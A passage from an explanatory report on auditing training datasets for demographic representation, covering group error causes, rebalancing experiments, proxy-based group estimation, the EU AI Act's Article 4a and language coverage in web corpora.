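Auditors who favour reflection and auditors who favour coverage disagree about the right mix of records, but both assume that the mix matters. If it doesn't, a developer who pays for 800 more records from group C wastes the money. Researchers have tested this assumption by training the same model on different mixes. The accuracy gap sometimes shrank a lot and sometimes hardly changed, depending largely on why a group's error rate was high.

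### Why a model does worse on one group

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into three parts:

group's error = variance + misfit + noise

Variance is the error that comes from having too few examples, so the model's predictions depend on which people happened to be in the data. Misfit is the error of a model that is too simple for the group's pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curved trend. Statisticians call misfit "bias", but it is different from selection bias and label bias. Noise is the error that remains because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

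| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Predictions for the group change a lot when the developer retrains on another random sample | More records from the group |
| Misfit | A more flexible model makes fewer errors on the group with the same records | A different model |
| Noise | The group's error levels off, however many records the developer adds and whichever model they try | New information about each person |

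One experiment used US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records shrank the gap in miss rates by 40%, so variance was part of the problem. But the fitted curves suggested that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points.

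The gap was much wider among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded facts may explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's. If so, dividing "manager" into finer categories would help more than adding more managers to the data.

Adding data looked more promising for a model that predicted book ratings from review text. Its squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and the analysis suggested that more reviews of books by authors of the under-represented gender might eliminate the difference.

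A group's size is a poor guide to its error rate. When the same researchers predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, the model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients out of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the patients and White patients made up 70.8%. If two groups differ in noise, a developer can equalise their error rates only by collecting new information or by making the model less accurate for one of them than it could be.

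### A formula for group size

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the data:

error of group g ≈ σ²/n_gᵖ + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the total number of records. σ shows how much the group's accuracy depends on having its own records, so the mix makes no difference if σ is zero. τ shows how much the group benefits from records in general; if it is zero, other groups' records don't help. The exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls as records are added, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

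A simple version for the invented city is

error = floor + 1/√n

where n counts only the group's own records. Moving 800 of the 20,000 records from A to C gives C 1,000 records instead of 200. C's error falls by about 3.9 percentage points and A's rises by about 0.02, because A had so many records that it barely misses 800. The table shows how far each group would be above its floor with this mix and some others.

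| Records from A / B / C | A | B | C | City average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 / 3,800 / 200 (original) | 0.79 | 1.62 | 7.07 | 1.31 |
| 15,200 / 3,800 / 1,000 (800 moved) | 0.81 | 1.62 | 3.16 | 1.13 |
| 14,000 / 5,000 / 1,000 (city's proportions) | 0.85 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 1.10 |
| 11,940 / 6,010 / 2,050 (lowest average) | 0.92 | 1.29 | 2.21 | 1.07 |
| 6,667 each | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

Rolf and colleagues prove that if σ is the same for every group, average error is lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). In the city p is ½, so the power is ⅔, and C should get about 10% of the records although it is 5% of the population. Even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should therefore over-represent small groups, if the groups are about equally hard to learn.

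None of these mixes changes the floors. If C's floor is 12% and A's is 5%, moving the 800 records narrows the gap between them from 13.3 points to 9.4, and an equal split would still leave a gap of 7 points.

Real data follow the formula only loosely. The researchers varied one group's share of the training set in five datasets, keeping the set's size fixed. Overall error stayed nearly flat across a wide range of mixes, though the groups' own errors could change considerably. Overall error rose sharply when a group almost disappeared, for example when images of patients aged 55 or over made up less than about 20% of a set of skin images.

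The formula is also hard to use for planning. In one test, the researchers fitted it to pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to estimate what share of the next 40,000 should come from one of two genres. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes kept the worse-off genre's error lower than an equal or a proportional split did, but a developer with only one pilot sample could get a very poor mix.

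### Men and women in chest X-rays

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) varied the share of training images that came from women, using 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The images came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with 14 diseases. The researchers kept the number of training images fixed, gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

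Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained on only one sex had a lower AUC for the other. When a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC was still significantly lower than with an equal split. But for either sex, there was no significant difference between training on that sex alone and training on equal numbers of men and women. Equal numbers therefore improved AUC for the minority without detectably lowering it for the majority. The pattern held for two other types of neural network and for CheXpert, another large image collection.

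This is good evidence that severe imbalance does harm, but Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found that balancing the data often doesn't remove the gap. Some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 images, so the researchers used one per patient to stop a few people from dominating. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), models did better on men in the NIH collection even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they did better on women regardless of the mix of men and women in the training data.

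One suspected cause was breast tissue, which can hide part of the lung. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, a 2024 review, notes that the tissue makes the task harder for human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two-fifths of every image to exclude the breasts, and the gap remained. They then trained models on each collection and tested them on both. For pneumothorax, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the models were trained on.

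That result suggests a problem with the NIH test images or their labels, which no change to the training mix could fix. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers found signs that many images labelled "no finding" did show a disease. Models can also rely on signs of treatment to detect a disease. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients who had no chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat it. A model that relies on drains does worst on patients who haven't had treatment yet, and adding more X-rays of women with drains would not fix that.

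### Which Californians a formula fits

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared reflection and coverage directly, using census records of 195,665 people in California. They predicted the logarithm of income from nine facts such as age, education and hours worked. They drew samples of 31,306 people from a training set of 156,532. One sample matched the population's mix of age, sex and race. Another, the density sample, favoured people whose records were unlike anybody else's. They chose a third to maximise geometric variety.

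| Training data | Squared error | Disparity between White and Native American people |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.791 | 0.229 |
| Proportional sample | 0.792 | 0.240 |
| Density sample | 0.832 | 0.164 |
| Geometric sample | 0.799 | 0.214 |

The density sample reduced the disparity by about a third compared with the proportional sample, but raised the squared error by 5%. The disparity measures how much the distribution of *predicted* incomes depends on a person's group, not how much accuracy differs between groups, so a model can reduce it by making worse predictions. A separate measure that takes actual income into account also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, which is modest evidence that the density sample treated the groups more equally.

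The model's poor fit probably explains the trade-off better than sampling variance does. Training on five times as many people barely reduced the error, so the proportional sample was already big enough. The model was a linear formula, which cannot fit everybody, and changing the mix changed whom it fitted best. A more flexible model might have reduced the disparity with less of a trade-off.

Matching California's proportions was an advantage only when the target population resembled California's. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density sample gave better predictions in 41 of the 50 places.

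### Face recognition and where developers work

Only the developer of a commercial face recognition system can vary its training mix, but NIST's 2019 tests offered a clue about its effect because they covered algorithms from nearly 100 developers in different countries. NIST found a large excess of false matches for Asian faces in most algorithms, but not in some developed in Asia, and the pattern was reversed in some from China.

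This fits the case for broader coverage in training data, because developers in China probably trained on more Chinese faces. Patrick Grother, who led the study, called the results an encouraging sign for more diverse training data. But the study did not test causes, and the developers may have differed in other ways, such as how they tuned their software. According to the NIST report, some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable gap in false matches.

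NIST has continued the tests. Its web page *FRTE Demographics*, with a summary table last updated in March 2025, mentions under-representation in training data as one possible cause of the differences. It also says that failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality. Better lighting at a border gate might therefore help some travellers more than new training data would.

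In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the newest programs for estimating age from a face also had lower average errors and smaller demographic disparities. As with the results by country, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the mix of data.

### Models that somebody else has already trained

Developers now often fine-tune a large pretrained model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied whether the mix of that smaller dataset matters. For each attribute, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The tasks used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits.

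The mix of data made no difference for some attributes. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it was fine-tuned on only older patients or on no older patients. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on no images from that source.

Separation predicted which groups would benefit from rebalancing. It measures how differently the pretrained model represents two groups internally when their members have the same label. With the digits, for example, a model telling odd numbers from even ones can treat a red 3 and a green 3 alike, so the mix of colours is irrelevant, but it cannot learn about an 8 from examples of a 2. The usual reasons for rebalancing did not predict the benefit, since groups that had been rare in the original training data often gained nothing from a larger share, as did some groups with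 high error rates.

Alloula and colleagues measure separation with the total variation distance, the same measure an auditor can use to compare a dataset with a census. They prove that if the distance is at most ε and the pretrained representation stays fixed, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

For example, if the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 percentage point, no new mix could change either group's accuracy by more than 5 points. A developer can calculate this limit before paying for any records, but the estimate is unreliable for very small groups.

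For two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images, balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure improved the groups' average accuracy by 2 or 3 points. An auditor of models like these might learn more from the mix of X-ray angles in the data than from the share of women.

The mix of race and sex in training data may still matter. The experiment put all non-white patients in one group, which could hide a benefit to a smaller one. It also varied only the fine-tuning data. The pretrained models may have performed adequately because their first million images already included enough people from each group. A developer who starts with a model pretrained on a narrower range of people could get a different result.

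### When rebalancing fails or does harm

A developer can rebalance existing data by discarding records from large groups, repeating records from small groups, or giving the small groups' records more weight. In the invented city, making the groups equal would mean keeping only 600 of the 20,000 records, or repeating each of C's records 80 times, which risks the model memorising them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared the three methods on two image benchmarks. The choice of method had a large effect on accuracy for the worst-off group but almost none on average accuracy, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the difference.

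Weighting existing records is a weak substitute for adding new ones. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting helped most when a group was very small, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have, and it increased the error on book reviews. Adding records can also do harm. Of 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from one study, and all of those were benign. Leaving that study out of the training set raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

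As in some of the tests of AEquity, a gap can also shrink because some people get worse results. Bahiru and colleagues balanced their face dataset across 189 combinations of age, race and gender, and the largest racial gap in correct gender labels fell by more than half compared with the next-best dataset. Black women gained, but the model correctly labelled only 73.5% of Black men and 78.5% of white women, against 92.5% and 83.0% with UTKFace. (The models' different test images may account for some of this.)

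Balancing the data slightly reduced performance, with little apparent benefit, in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), which predicted patients' demographics from tissue slides. The AUC for race fell in all 25 organs, from an average of 0.662 to 0.644, and the ranking of the racial groups stayed much the same. Predicting demographics is an unusual task, and balancing might affect a model for diagnosing disease differently.

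Even a dataset in which every combination of group and label is equally common can produce an unfair model. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) therefore advises against balancing by default and recommends first working out how the group, the label and the other variables in the data affect one another.

### What to try before buying records

Matching the population is a good policy when a simple model has to serve one stable population and the aim is a low average error, as in California. It is a worse policy if the model will be used elsewhere or if small groups still have too few examples. Coverage works best for a group that differs from the others in ways that matter for the task and whose error is still falling as its records increase. Neither policy helps much with noise or biased labels.

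A developer in the invented city can check whether C has too few records before buying more, by training on 50, 100 and then all 200 of them while keeping the rest of the data the same. Under the illustrative rule with a floor of 12%, C's error would be about 26%, 22% and 19%. A fall that steep is a good reason to buy more records. If the error were 19% all three times, the developer should try a more flexible model, check C's labels, and look for facts about C that the dataset doesn't record. The test set needs at least a few hundred people from C, or chance could hide the whole effect.

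## Whether groups can be counted when their labels are missing

To count group C's records or test a model on them, the developer has to know which records came from C. Most real datasets have no column for this, so the auditor has to get the attribute from another source or estimate the group's size without identifying its members.

### Why the column is missing

American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages, where they must (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits most uses of data on ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Companies also avoid collecting such data because they fear bad publicity and are used to holding as little personal data as possible, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness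 of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021).

A model can treat groups differently even when its data has no column for group membership. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives an example based on a Dutch audit. A government agency wants to catch students who claim a larger grant by pretending to live away from their parents. Its system uses a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. None of these records ethnicity, but one of them, or a combination, could predict it well enough to act as a proxy. To find out, the agency needs to know the ethnicity of some students.

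### Asking, linking, judging and predicting

Asking people is the most direct method and lets them describe themselves, but it can introduce selection bias. If 30% of group C in the city's dataset replied, compared with 60% of everyone else, C would make up 0.5% of the replies instead of 1%.

An auditor can also link the dataset to records that already contain the attribute. North Carolina's voter register, for example, includes names and self-reported race. Linking fails for people who are missing from the other source or whose details don't match. Published averages are a poor substitute for individual records. In the Dutch case, the agency could not rely on ethnicity figures by postcode because they described all residents, and students with grants might differ from residents as a whole.

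When photographs lack group labels, annotators can assign them based on appearance. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) had three non-experts sort faces by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. The annotators agreed so rarely on types III and IV that the researchers merged the two. Annotators record how a person looks, which may differ from how that person identifies, and Fabris and colleagues warn that assigning people to categories can itself harm them.

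Finally, a program can predict the attribute from a name, an address or a face. This takes little effort even for millions of records, but the errors can be large enough to reverse an audit's conclusion.

### How a good classifier hides a shortage

Group C is 5% of the invented city but only 1% of the dataset, or 200 of 20,000 records. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of C's records and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else's. It flags 180 records from C and 990 from other groups. The total of 1,170 is 5.85% of the dataset, so an auditor who compared it with the census would see no shortage of C.

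The mistake comes from C's small size. Even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them when 99% of people are outside the group. In general,

reported share = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the fraction of C that the classifier finds, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the fraction of other people it wrongly flags. Rearranging gives the correction that Fabris and colleagues describe:

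true share = (reported share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the city, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the right answer.

The correction works only if the classifier does better than chance (otherwise the denominator is zero or negative) and the auditor knows both rates. The auditor has to measure these rates on people whose group is known, then assume that the classifier has the same rates on the dataset, although C's share can differ. If the auditor measured an FPR of 4% on sharp studio portraits but the true FPR on the dataset's blurrier pictures was 5%, the corrected share would be 2.2%, more than double the true share. With a measured FPR of 6%, the corrected share would be negative.

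Chance also adds error. If the auditor measures the FPR on 1,000 people, the margin of error on C's corrected share is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out 5% but too large to tell 1% from 2%. Finding the true group of 1,000 records picked at random from the dataset would give a margin of about 0.6 points without a classifier. For a group this rare, the classifier is mainly useful when the auditor cannot get true labels for the dataset itself.

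The correction also does not show which of the 1,170 flagged people are among the 15% who are from C. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of C and 10% of everybody else, and that its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. The model's error rate would be 11.5% for the flagged people and 10% for the rest, so a 10-point accuracy gap would look like a 1.5-point gap.

### Estimating a gap without labelling anyone

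Fabris and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes measure a gap between groups from group shares alone. Suppose a bank approves 60% of its applicants and, by the corrected estimates, group C makes up 3% of the approved applicants and 7% of the rejected ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, 18 from group C are approved and 28 are rejected, an approval rate of 39%. Among everyone else, 582 of 954 are approved, or 61%.

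The bank needs a small separate set of people whose group it knows. The researchers recommend fitting one estimator to the approved people in that set and another to the rejected ones, because the classifier may make different mistakes on each. Their approach beat earlier methods in experiments on five common difficulties, such as a change in the population after the bank collected its labels. Two of the techniques estimated the gap accurately but were poor at predicting any individual's group, so a company would have less information about individuals to misuse.

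These experiments covered gaps in approval rates. Gaps in error rates are harder to measure, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Race from names and addresses

In the United States, auditors often predict race with a formula that combines two facts about a person:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that place. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other. American regulators used the method in several cases against car lenders between 2013 and 2016, and critics questioned whether it was reliable enough.

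Xin and colleagues checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts.

| Group | Self-reported share | Predicted share | Members correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.9% | 70.6% | 91% |
| Black | 23.4% | 20.5% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 5.1% | 5.4% | 79% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 1.4% | 57% |
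| Others | 3.0% | 2.0% | 13% |

The predicted shares are fairly close to the true ones because many of the errors cancel out. They might be accurate enough for a rough head count. But the program labelled about a third of Black voters as White, and such errors distort any comparison of how the groups fare.

The researchers then compared car insurance premiums. Using self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mislabelling on its own would have shrunk the difference to $1.71, since each predicted group contains members of the others. Yet with predicted race the difference was $3.42. The program is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, so its predictions partly measure where people live, and premiums depend on that too. Adjusting for age, gender and local economic conditions did not remove the problem: the figures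 were then $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with predicted race. (The study assigned each voter an average premium for their postcode, age and gender, which probably made location matter more than it would with individual premiums.)

An auditor can use the predicted probabilities instead of a single label, so that somebody with a 30% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.3 of a member. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate for the people in the dataset. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested a probability-based method on census records and compared the results with the recorded race. For the contrast between groups that the proxy captured best, the estimate was 0.034 and the true figure was 0.028. The paper presents the audit as a cautionary example because a ready-made race predictor may not meet the method's assumptions.

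### A statistical test for collections of faces

Lafargue and colleagues designed a test for face datasets that allows for a classifier's mistakes. They tried it on 10,000 computer-generated faces and on 1,500 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their annotators labelled every face, so the researchers could check what result the test would have given with fewer labels. The classifier they trained got the skin type right for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the CelebA pictures.

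Their parity test asks whether a group's share matches a target, such as 50% for women or the world's share for a skin type. It has four steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on faces with known labels.
2. If it is 76%, pick 24% of the predicted labels at random and replace them with labels drawn from the target distribution.
3. Test whether the resulting share differs from the target by more than chance would explain.
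4. Repeat with new random replacements and take the median result.

The researchers use three standard statistical tests and report a mismatch if at least two find one. A second procedure compares two attributes, for example whether women and men have the same mix of skin types. It swaps some predicted women and men to allow for errors in the gender predictions, and replaces some predicted skin types with the annotators' labels.

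The generated faces failed the parity test for gender and for nearly every age group and skin type. Women in that set were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type, and men were 1.41 times as likely to have the darkest. In CelebA, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men.

Allowing for error made the tests more lenient. In the comparisons between women and men, it changed 88 of 126 results, 84 of them towards finding no difference. Lafargue and colleagues accept this because they would rather miss some imbalances than put people off with false alarms. That is a reasonable aim for a tool that companies choose to use, but it makes a pass weak evidence that a dataset is balanced.

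The parity test also does not correct the kind of error that hid the shortage of group C. Replacing labels with draws from the target can only move the reported share towards the target. In the city, the classifier is about 95% accurate, so the auditor would replace 5% of the labels and the reported share would move from 5.85% to about 5.81%. With 20,000 records, the auditor would conclude from the test that C was *over*-represented. An auditor should therefore correct the share first and use the test only to judge whether any remaining difference could be due to chance.

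### An audit with some of the labels hidden

Organisations often know the attribute for only some people. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied how this affects an audit that compares several ways of making a model fairer and recommends one.

The study used US census survey data to predict income, employment, public health insurance and moving house. For each of these four tasks, Tomar split the data into training and test sets in 28 ways, by year or by state, and ran each split with five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). This gave 560 clusters. In each cluster, Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the methods under comparison. In some runs the hidden labels were chosen at random, and in others the largest group kept four times as many labels as the rest.

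Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. That sounds alarming, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different seed changed it in 53.8%. The recommendation was unstable to begin with. (The reruns also drew different records, so they measure more than the program's random choices.)

With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, partly because of how the program broke ties. Two of the methods need labels, and without them they produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, so the program chose between the identical models alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

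Tomar also examined threshold optimisation, which gives each group its own cut-off score to equalise error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it made things worse by some measure for groups defined by both. But only 1.7% of the cases where it narrowed a gap were accurate enough for the audit to recommend. Of these, 61.7% made things worse for groups defined by both, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 55.0% that reruns of ordinary training produced. Threshold optimisation mostly narrowed gaps by making the model worse for everybody. On average, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off group.

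Tomar's advice is to publish nine pieces of information with an audit's results.

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every candidate method; the rule for choosing one; any candidates with identical predictions |
| Is the result more than ordinary variation? | The same figure from reruns with complete labels; the share of labels available; whether some groups lost more labels than others |
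| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for intersectional groups; accuracy for the worst-off group; which group that is and how often it changes |

An organisation with incomplete labels can rerun the audit with complete ones only on the people whose labels it has. The study also does not show that missing labels are harmless, because Tomar hid them only from the methods and used the full set to measure the results. An auditor without labels would not know how large the gaps were in the first place.

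### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European law now gives more organisations a way to obtain those labels. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article has been in force since 27 July 2026 and replaces a narrower exception that covered only providers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and policing. A provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it.

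Paragraph 1 lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Paragraph 2 extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everybody who relies on the article must meet six conditions, in addition to the GDPR's usual rules:

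1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
3. It controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
4. It does not send the data to anybody else or let other parties see them.
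5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Paragraph 2 ends with the statement that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias or correct it. A company outside the high-risk category may therefore collect the data but need not. (Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their datasets for bias.)

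Some of these conditions could make auditing harder. The fourth seems to bar independent auditors as well as data brokers from seeing the data, and nobody can repeat the check once the data are deleted. The first is also difficult to apply, because Van Bekkum points out that a developer needs a representative sample of real data to make representative synthetic data, so avoiding sensitive data altogether may be impossible.

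### Privacy and the need to measure

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle but objected that the draft weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". They wanted the exception limited to cases where the possible harm was serious enough, and asked for examples of systems that would qualify. They also found the word "may" unclear because it could imply a new duty to look for bias.

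Lawmakers met most of these objections. The final text restores the strict necessity standard and rules out a new duty under paragraph 2. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give one example, a tool for scoring applications for public permits or licences. The article lists the kinds of harm that count but sets no threshold for how serious they must be, so companies still have a lot of discretion.

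ECNL, a European civil society group, opposes the extension itself. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), it argues that letting every AI provider and deployer use sensitive data conflicts with the principles that data collection should be minimal and proportionate to the need. It adds that using such data is only one of many ways to tackle discrimination, and that the AI Act already had suitable measures for high-risk systems. A list of people's ethnicity or sexual orientation can leak, or a later owner of the company can use it for something else, and outsiders can't easily check whether a promise to delete it was kept.

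Supporters of the exception answer that nobody can correct a bias they cannot measure. Van Bekkum gives the example of Breeze, a Dutch dating app. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights said Breeze must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk systems, so the old exception did not allow Breeze to use the ethnicity data it would need to check the result. Article 4a could now allow this. The data protection authorities themselves acknowledge that undetected bias may pose a wider risk than the processing needed to find it.

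ECNL's point about other remedies is strongest for fixing a known problem, since a developer can improve a label or collect better pictures without keeping a permanent record of anyone's ethnicity. The point is weaker for finding the problem, because measuring how often the substitutes for sensitive data are wrong also requires some true labels.

How much sensitive data an audit needs depends on the question. To find out whether group C is underrepresented in the dataset, the developer in the invented city could ask 1,000 randomly chosen people in it which group they belong to, keep only the totals and delete the answers. If nearly everybody replied, about 10 would be from C, clearly fewer than the 50 expected from the census. But 10 people are far too few to measure a model's error rate for C. To do that, the developer would have to identify all 200 members of C in the dataset and probably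 find more.

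## Whether very large or undisclosed datasets can be audited

The developer in the invented city could write to everybody in the dataset because it had only 20,000 records, but nobody can do that with the data behind a large language model, the kind of model that runs a chatbot. These models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the web. The collected text, called a corpus, can contain hundreds of billions of words and rarely comes with a record of who wrote them. Many developers also keep their corpora secret.

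Secrecy hinders an audit more than size does. The precision of a random sample barely depends on the size of the corpus, so an auditor who can download it can estimate its main proportions from a few thousand randomly chosen pages. The auditor still needs a targeted search to assess how small groups are represented. If the corpus is undisclosed, the auditor has to rely on what the developer publishes and how the model behaves.

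### Whom a web corpus should represent

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by an American non-profit of the same name. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, describes its aim as a dataset that is "representative of the open web". But even a perfect copy of the web would leave out people who write nothing on it. An auditor could instead compare a corpus with the speakers of each language, the people who wrote the text, the people it describes, or the future users of the model.

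Speakers of a language are the easiest group to count. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the share of pages in each of 30 languages in a March 2026 Common Crawl release. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Share of pages per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 2.7% |
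| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.45% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.83% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.18% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 4.4% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.058% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.013% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 11.5% |

Per speaker, Czech has about 900 times as many pages as Tagalog. Hindi, the world's third most spoken language, makes up only about 0.2% of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026). These comparisons are rough because the program that identified the languages probably undercounts those with non-Latin scripts, and because many people write online in a second language. Most of the Philippine web is in English, so Filipinos may be better represented than Tagalog is.

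Authors are harder to identify. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, an English corpus that Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 pages. They located the servers for 175,000 random pages and found 51.3% in the United States. India, with the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. Many websites rent servers abroad, so server location is a weak guide to where authors live. Some of the text was foreign patents that software had translated into English. These came from Google's patent search, the website that supplied the most text.

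State media are a major source of text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) examined FineWeb-2, a recent multilingual corpus also built from Common Crawl, and found that state media supplied 17.8% of its Uyghur pages and 8.3% of its Turkmen pages, compared with 0.2% of its Chinese pages.

The people described in a source can differ from both its authors and its readers. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) studied a public database that volunteers edit. The database listed German as a language of 26.5% of the people in it and Hindi as a language of 0.17%. (Volunteers may fill in the language more often for some nationalities than for others.)

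Counting people also doesn't show how a corpus describes them. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A model trained on C4 was also more positive about Jewish people than Arab people when it had to choose between ethnicities in questions such as who was a bad driver. This does not prove that the corpus caused the model's preference, but the difference in wording varied by source and was absent from Al Jazeera's articles.

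Future users are the hardest population to define because thousands of companies may build products on one model. It is easier for an auditor to compare one product's test data with its users than to compare the original corpus with everyone who might use the model.

### What can remove a page

A page has to pass several steps before it becomes training data, and each can remove some people's writing more often than others'.

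A crawler is a program that starts from a list of web addresses and follows links from page to page. It tends to miss pages that few other pages link to, and it cannot reach private messages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English. To correct this, it has asked volunteers for addresses in other languages. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 people had contributed and the starting list had gained over 4,700 addresses.

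Multilingual websites are another possible source of bias. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. A crawler that saved only the English version of such a site would miss four other languages on average.

Next, a program identifies the language of each page. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these programs on web text in 109 languages, labelled by more than 80 annotators. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of a language's text and rarely mislabels other text as that language. GlotLID, one of the best programs, averaged 96.5 out of 100 on a standard test of clean, professionally translated text but 68.6 on the web text. CLD2, which Common Crawl uses, covers only 68 of the 109 languages, so it can't label the others correctly.

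The problem may be worse than the test results suggest, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing language-identification programs to find pages for the annotators. Languages that those programs never recognise were unlikely to appear in the test. Some volunteers had almost nothing to label.

Rare languages have the same problem as group C did with the imperfect classifier. Suppose a language makes up 0.001% of a billion pages, or 10,000 pages. A program finds 9,000 of them but also mislabels 0.006% of the other pages as being in that language, which was GlotLID's average false-alarm rate across 1,351 languages. That adds about 60,000 pages in other languages, so only 13% of the collection is in the right language.

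Closely related languages are easy to confuse. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that in corpora built with one procedure for all languages, the Bosnian part is much larger than the Serbian part. This does not match the numbers of speakers, probably because the two languages were confused.

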